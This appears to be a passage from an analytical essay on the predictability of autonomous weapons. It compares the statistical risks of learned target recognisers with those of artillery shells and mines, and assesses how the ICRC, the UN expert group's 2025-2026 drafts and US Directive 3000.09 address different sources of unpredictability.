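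The passage is more convincing as a claim about swarms, because the probabilities are hard to obtain. Interactions appear only when the whole swarm flies, so every trial must use the whole swarm. To show that ten munitions fall into a dangerous pattern on at most 1 per cent of flights, testers need about 300 flights without the pattern, or 3,000 munition sorties, in one set of conditions. In the earlier example, ten munitions followed each other in a ring. That pattern depended on the number of munitions and the width of the search area, so tests with five munitions or over a wider area would have given no evidence about it.

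Simulation can supply thousands of such flights cheaply, but the resulting limit applies only to what happens in the simulator. The words "anticipated environmental inputs" in the ICRC's paper point to the same weakness. A probability distribution covers only the situations that somebody thought to include, and with a swarm many more could be missed. If each of ten munitions can be in any of five relevant situations, the swarm has nearly 10 million combinations.

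That is a reason to distrust a probability based on little evidence, but a commander might still be able to use a well-supported one. Three munitions with a written rule for spacing, tested over the same strait for years, might give him better grounds for a forecast than a single munition with a new neural network.

### How shells scatter

Wood's *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that statistical uncertainty after launch is not new. An autonomous weapon carries out a process that a person started, much like a shell following its trajectory, and a shell may also drift in unforeseen ways. Some AI processes are deterministic and others vary randomly, but neither kind makes a weapon wholly unpredictable. Wood argues that a commander should ask whether a weapon is predictable enough for a particular mission, and that less predictable weapons should be permitted for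 fewer missions.

Simple arithmetic shows what gunners know about a shell. Suppose half of a gun's shells land within 50 metres of the aim point, and the spread follows a bell curve that is the same in every direction. The share that lands more than r metres away is then

2^(−(r/50)²).

That gives about 6 per cent beyond 100 metres, 0.2 per cent beyond 150 metres, and 0.0015 per cent beyond 200 metres. (Real shells usually scatter more along the line of fire than across it, and a wrong map reference can send all of them far away.)

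The comparison with shells holds in several respects. A gunner can't predict where the next shell will land, just as the munition's operator can't predict which vehicle will match. Nobody knows in advance which shells will fail to explode. A fuze that works on a hard test range may fail more often in deep mud, so estimating a dud rate depends on representative trials as much as estimating a false-match rate does. Shells can also share an error, as when gunners misjudge the wind and every shell lands to the same side. Firing more shells doesn't average out that mistake. It would be odd to reject the munition only because its errors are statistical.

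But the gunner's probabilities rest on much better evidence. To show by flawless trials alone that only 0.0015 per cent of shells land beyond 200 metres, an army would have to fire about 200,000 of them. It has no need to, because the laws of motion connect one shot with another. A slightly stronger wind or a slightly heavier shell moves the point of impact slightly, so a modest number of trials is enough to estimate the spread, and gunners can calculate how it will change at a longer range. No comparable law connects a network's score for a bus with its score for the same bus carrying luggage. The munition's testers therefore have to rely on the number of trials to a degree that the gunners don't. (The bell curve could itself be wrong for very rare, very large errors, so even the gunners shouldn't put much weight on the last figure.)

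The gunner can also map his uncertainty. The risk is highest at the aim point and falls quickly with distance, so he knows that a school 100 metres away is in much more danger than one 200 metres away. In the munition's box, a school bus in the far corner may be in more danger than a car parked beside a tank, if the network is likely to misclassify the bus as a tank. A commander can reduce the risk to the school from shells by moving the aim point away from it, but to keep the munition's errors away from the bus, he would have to exclude the bus's location from the box.

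Mistakes with shells are also easier to correct. An observer who sees the first shell land 80 metres too far left can tell the gunners to aim to the right. If the munition hits a bus, the observer knows that something is wrong with the recogniser, but not which vehicles to avoid next. An enemy may also be able to attract the munition by changing the load on a lorry, which wouldn't work with a shell.

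### A bomb or a drone

Wood's main example compares an autonomous drone with a bomb. An enemy command centre in a city contains soldiers and five to ten civilians, and is next to an office building. A bomb would kill everyone inside the centre and might damage the offices. A small armed drone would kill every soldier, but would probably also shoot three to five civilians, because its software mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood concludes that if the bomb is permissible, the drone must be too, because it would harm civilians less.

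Critics may object that the bomb kills civilians incidentally, while the drone selects them as targets. Wood answers that a drone is not an agent and can't choose to attack anyone, and that the person who launches either weapon is aiming at the command centre. This addresses who is responsible, but it assumes that somebody already knows how many civilians the drone will shoot and why, which may not be true when a new recogniser is used in a new building.

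The gap hardly matters in this example. If the drone stayed inside the centre, it would kill no more civilians than the bomb would, even if it mistook every one of them for a soldier. The walls limit the harm whatever the false-match rate is. The example munition's single warhead also limits the harm, since one flight can destroy only one wrong vehicle. But a commander considering a launch into its 20 square kilometres couldn't bomb all 204 vehicles instead. He would compare the munition with aiming at a known tank or not attacking, and he needs to know the false-match rate to do that.

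The case for the drone is therefore strong when a fixed boundary keeps the worst outcome acceptable, but weaker when the worst outcome would be unacceptable and the only reason to think it unlikely is an estimated probability.

### Grading the evidence as well as the risk

In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues offer a structured way to make such decisions. They note that predictability is a matter of degree, so a ban on unpredictable weapons requires somebody to decide how much unpredictability is too much. They would also consider predictability together with other risks, because a highly unpredictable component that can do almost no harm might be acceptable.

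Their method adapts one that the UN's climate panel uses. Assessors examine the hazard (such as the weapon's autonomy, range and explosive load), who and what is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and which measures could reduce the harm. They then use a table of likelihood and severity to rate the risk as negligible, low, high or extreme. Deciding how much risk is tolerable is a separate step, which Blanchard and colleagues would leave to a forum of governments, armed forces, humanitarian organisations and others.

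The table Blanchard and colleagues give as an illustration is too coarse for the example munition. Its lowest band of likelihood runs from 0 to 20 per cent, so the original munition, with a 19 per cent chance of striking a civilian vehicle, falls in the same band as the improved one, with a 0.2 per cent chance. If the assessors call the harm "serious", the second most severe of five grades, the table rates both weapons as a negligible risk. Few people would call a 19 per cent chance of striking a civilian vehicle negligible. They present the table only as a starting point, and mention continuous scales as an alternative, which would remove this fault.

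Their treatment of evidence is more useful. Assessors grade the knowledge behind each estimate as strong, medium or weak, and treat a low likelihood with weak support like a higher one with strong support. In the illustrative table, moving up one band raises the risk of a serious harm from negligible to high. An army could base these grades on the number of independent trials and how closely their conditions match the mission. Two munitions might both have flawless records, one from 600 vehicles over summer fields and the other from 60,000 vehicles in all seasons. Only the second would deserve a strong grade for a launch over snow, provided enough of its trials took place over snow.

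Blanchard and colleagues propose the grades because subjective judgements of likelihood and severity could lead two regulators, or the same one in different years, to rate similar weapons differently. The grades also give makers an incentive to run more trials, because better evidence would let an army use their weapon on missions it would otherwise have to refuse. But if nobody has flown over a town, an accurate grade for using the weapon there may remain weak until the day of the attack.

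## Which kinds of unpredictability the rules address

No treaty states how much evidence an army needs before it launches an autonomous weapon over a town. The general law of armed conflict applies, but lawyers disagree about what it requires for a weapon that learns. Three texts are more detailed: the ICRC's position paper, the elements for an instrument that the UN's expert group agreed on in September 2026, and the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. Of these, only the directive is binding, and it applies only to US forces.

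### Weapons that are indiscriminate by nature

Customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, prohibits any weapon that an army cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects it cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC argues that this ban already covers some autonomous weapons, because a user must know what a weapon will do in order to direct it. If the weapon's design keeps the user from understanding, predicting or explaining its output, the user lacks that knowledge, and using the weapon is "tantamount to blind firing".

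This makes the weapon itself unlawful, however careful its user is. By contrast, a soldier who fires a rifle blindly into a market makes an indiscriminate attack with a lawful weapon. The ICRC says a weapon is lawful by nature only if an army can use it lawfully in all its normal or expected circumstances of use.

The argument concerns learned behaviour, especially in weapons that keep learning after activation, which may apply force in ways their users did not foresee. The ICRC extends the argument to complex swarms, but this extension depends on how well commanders can make decisions using probabilities. The argument gives little reason to object to a weapon whose only unpredictability comes from its surroundings, because anyone can understand how a mechanism such as a pressure plate works.

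The argument is weakest where it moves from "opaque" to "unpredictable". Nobody can state the rule that the example munition's frozen network follows, but the munition may still have a long and steady record over familiar fields. The ICRC allows for this by writing that opacity "may" prevent prediction. But its paper words the proposed ban in two ways. The summary would prohibit weapons whose "functioning and effects" people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, while the recommendation in the body mentions only effects. The munition could be banned under the first wording, because nobody can explain how its network functions. Under the second, its makers could argue that its effects over those fields are well understood.

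### Assessing every possible strike

The ICRC also concludes from the rules on attacks that commanders must make sure, before activation, that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, across the whole area and period of operation, whoever or whatever triggers them. It treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, because no person makes a legal judgement after that. Amended Protocol II, a 1996 treaty on mines, similarly applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment a soldier lays the mine.

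Taken literally, this would forbid nearly every launch. Any of the 200 civilian vehicles in the munition's box could be struck, whether the false-match rate is 0.5 per cent or 0.005 per cent. The ICRC probably means something less strict, since elsewhere it asks only for reasonable certainty, and here it tells commanders to allow for "reasonably foreseeable" changes. Even so, the commander's work grows quickly with area and time. With 204 vehicles over 30 minutes, a commander must account for 6,120 vehicle-minutes, compared with 60 for 4 tanks alone in a small field over 15 minutes.

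The duty mainly concerns surroundings, but a learned recogniser makes it harder to fulfil because nobody can list everything the recogniser would classify as a tank. The commander can avoid this problem by choosing a place that contains only military targets, and the ICRC wants to confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians.

Even software that identified every object correctly would miss some changes. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. The bus looks the same in both uses, so no test of the software would reveal the problem.

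### The expert group's clauses

The UN group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked for more than two years on a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The version of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), records provisional agreement, with no part final until the whole text was.

Its central clause prohibits the use of such weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as the law requires in the circumstances of use. The clause covers effects whatever their cause, so unknown traffic, a recogniser that behaves strangely, one that drifts, or a swarm flying in a ring could each put a weapon's use in breach of it. Because the clause refers to circumstances, the same munition may be lawful over empty fields and unlawful near a town.

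Under a second clause, states should ensure that effects "can be adequately anticipated and controlled by those responsible for their use". The means it lists are limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. The same limits reduced situational uncertainty for the example munition. They also cap the harm a bad network can do, but they don't make its mistakes easier to foresee.

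A separate clause covers change after activation. States should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Whether this rules out the reusable drone that learned from its own mistaken matches to classify lorries as tanks with high confidence depends on what "mission parameters" means. If the term means the orders, the drone has not modified them, because its ordered targets are still tanks. If the term includes the target profile, the drone has broken the rule, though perhaps only after many small changes that nobody would call significant individually. The clause needs a definition to cover this case, which is the one that most worries the ICRC.

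The draft addresses changes between missions by calling for a legal review of any modification that significantly affects targeting or the expected effects. It has no clause on interaction between weapons, but the realistic simulations it recommends could reveal some harmful interactions, and a limit on engagements could shorten a chain of strikes.

### The words that disappeared

According to the ICRC, paragraph 39(c) of the July 2026 draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in the way autonomous weapons operate and function. This requirement would have applied to learned behaviour itself, whereas the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate applies only to the results of that behaviour.

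In den Bosch told delegates on 3 September that some of them did not accept that the terms in paragraph 39 were agreed terms of humanitarian law or had a shared interpretation. The United Nations' transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that he had tried to meet the objection by adding explanations of what the terms required. The group adopted its report the following night, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped all four terms, along with references to design and development. Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text.

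The more general prohibition seems to have fared better. Paragraph 32 of the July draft banned the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye still listed that paragraph among those worded with "must", according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch confirms that the adopted report restricts systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law. In den Bosch presented the report a week later and said that its risk-reduction measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

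The deletions therefore matter most for learned behaviour. A state can now argue that it understands a weapon's effects from test results, even though nobody can explain the network that produces them. The objectors were right that the terms were ambiguous. One government could call a weapon predictable because its test scores were steady, while another could insist on a rule that people can read. But this ambiguity is a better reason to define "predictability" than to delete it.

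### A directive built on testing

The 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Rigorous testing must show that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. Weapons must also keep to the time and area their commanders intended. If they can't, they must end the engagement or ask an operator. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks are among the exceptions.

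Of the three texts, the directive is the most explicit about testing for interaction, because it requires testers to analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour. It also requires retesting after changes. But it sets no maximum false-match rate or minimum number of trials, so its protection against learned errors depends on how thorough the testers are.

| Rule | Surroundings | Learned behaviour | Change after activation | Interaction |
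|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC: no weapon whose output users cannot understand, predict or explain | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Yes, for complex swarms |
| ICRC: assess all possible strikes | Yes | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly |
| December 2025 draft: effects that users can anticipate and limit | Yes | Through effects | Through effects | Through effects |
| December 2025 draft: no significant change to mission parameters | No | No | Yes, depending on the definition | No |
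| Directive 3000.09: realistic testing and retesting | Partly | Yes, in conditions that testers try | Yes, if testers examine the changed system | Yes, with systems that testers have |

### Two more years in Geneva

The expert group's report went to the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. The states gave the group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", as Anews reports in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

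Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" and the conference settled on "develop". A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity and repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

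### Whether learned weapons need rules of their own

Simmons-Edler and colleagues want regulators to single out autonomous weapons that use modern AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. They argue that existing frameworks treat these weapons like any others, even though AI weapons fail in unfamiliar conditions in ways that older weapons do not. The amount of testing a network needs supports their case. A testing requirement written for ordinary software might let a maker stop after testing a munition on 600 vehicles when it needed 60,000.

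The drafters in Geneva preferred a definition that would still apply as technology changed. In den Bosch stated for the record before the adoption that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. According to the United Nations transcript, the definition covers a system if people choose a category of targets and the system determines which objects within it to engage. The example munition would therefore be covered with either kind of software. This has the advantage that a maker can't avoid the definition by arguing that its software isn't really AI, and that weapons with crude written rules stay covered.

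The two positions can be reconciled. A single definition can decide which weapons the rules cover, and extra duties can apply to any weapon whose triggering conditions nobody can state or whose software changes itself. The December draft already did this in part. Its clause on real-time machine learning applies only to weapons that learn, and in practice so does its clause on bias in data sets. But the draft did not require more testing for weapons whose behavior is harder to infer from their design.

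### Predictable and still harmful

A rule that demands predictability may favour the wrong weapon. Suppose one weapon kills three civilians in every attack. Another kills none in 99 attacks out of 100 and 30 in the remaining attack. Over 100 attacks, the first kills 300 civilians and the second kills 30, but the first is perfectly predictable. Similarly, a gun that fired at every warm, upright shape would be predictable, but it would also kill soldiers trying to surrender.

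The ICRC evidently accepts that predictability is not enough. It asks for a separate ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it thinks they would endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers in almost any realistic combat. The July draft contained no such ban.

Predictability still matters because other rules depend on it. A commander who knows that an attack will kill three civilians must judge whether that is excessive, and he commits a violation if he attacks when it is. With the second weapon, he can weigh an average of 0.3 deaths only if somebody has measured how often the rare disaster happens, which would take several hundred representative trials. A requirement of predictability therefore works best alongside limits on the harm itself.

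### Whether existing law and testing are enough

States sceptical of a treaty say the law already covers these weapons. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that humanitarian law fully applies to them, that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that the weapons could reduce the harm of war. It wants each state to choose its own form of human control. Türkiye said the agreed text creates no new legal standards and does not require constant human control at every phase of use. It also ruled out any duty to share source code or training data. The United States, like Russia, prefers national guidelines, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

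The ICRC's legal argument unintentionally supports the sceptics to some extent, because if customary law already forbids a weapon that nobody can understand, predict or explain, a treaty that repeats this may add little. The ICRC answers that developers and users need the limits spelled out, and that some of the restrictions it wants go beyond existing law. Austria warned in the United Nations discussion that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law.

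Austria's worry is well founded, especially for learned weapons. Two states could test the same recogniser honestly and reach opposite conclusions, one because it averaged over all traffic and the other because it looked at loaded lorries. The December draft left the exchange of legal review practices voluntary and allowed for commercial secrecy, so the states might not learn of the difference. National testing also can't show what happens when two countries' weapons meet. To remove these difficulties, a binding treaty would also need common ways of reporting tests, which states that guard their training data may refuse.

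### A mine and a recogniser in one valley

Suppose an army has cleared all civilians from a valley of 2 square kilometres and expects enemy tanks. The valley is fenced, but on average one civilian vehicle a month strays in. The army can either bury an old anti-vehicle mine in the only track, where it will stay live for years, or send the example munition to search for 30 minutes. The munition uses a frozen network that has made no errors on 60,000 civilian vehicles on similar ground.

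If no tank comes, the chance that a civilian vehicle reaches the mine within three months is about 95 per cent. A 30-day month has 1,440 half-hours, so the chance that one enters during the munition's search is about 1 in 1,440. At the tested limit of 0.005 per cent, the chance that the munition also mistakes it for a tank is about 1 in 29 million. Even if the network took every vehicle for a tank, the risk would be no higher than 1 in 1,440, the same as for a mine that the army dug up after half an hour.

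| Text | The old mine | The learned recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC, on understanding the weapon | Passes, since anyone can state what triggers it | Doubtful, since nobody can explain its matches |
| ICRC, on all possible strikes | Fails once nobody can vouch for who uses the track | Passes while the valley stays empty |
| December 2025 draft | May not count as a weapon that "identifies" targets; if it does, it probably fails for lack of a time limit | Probably passes, if operators can stop it in time or it disarms itself |
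| Directive 3000.09 | Outside its scope, which excludes mines | Probably passes, with senior approval |

Older treaties on mines would fill some of the gaps in the middle column. Among these tests, though, ranking the two weapons by how well people understand them favors the more dangerous one, while ranking them by their effects gives the right order. The test of understanding becomes more useful if the army moves the munition to a busy road, where the surroundings no longer limit what a mistaken match can hit and the commander has to rely on a false-match rate that may not hold.
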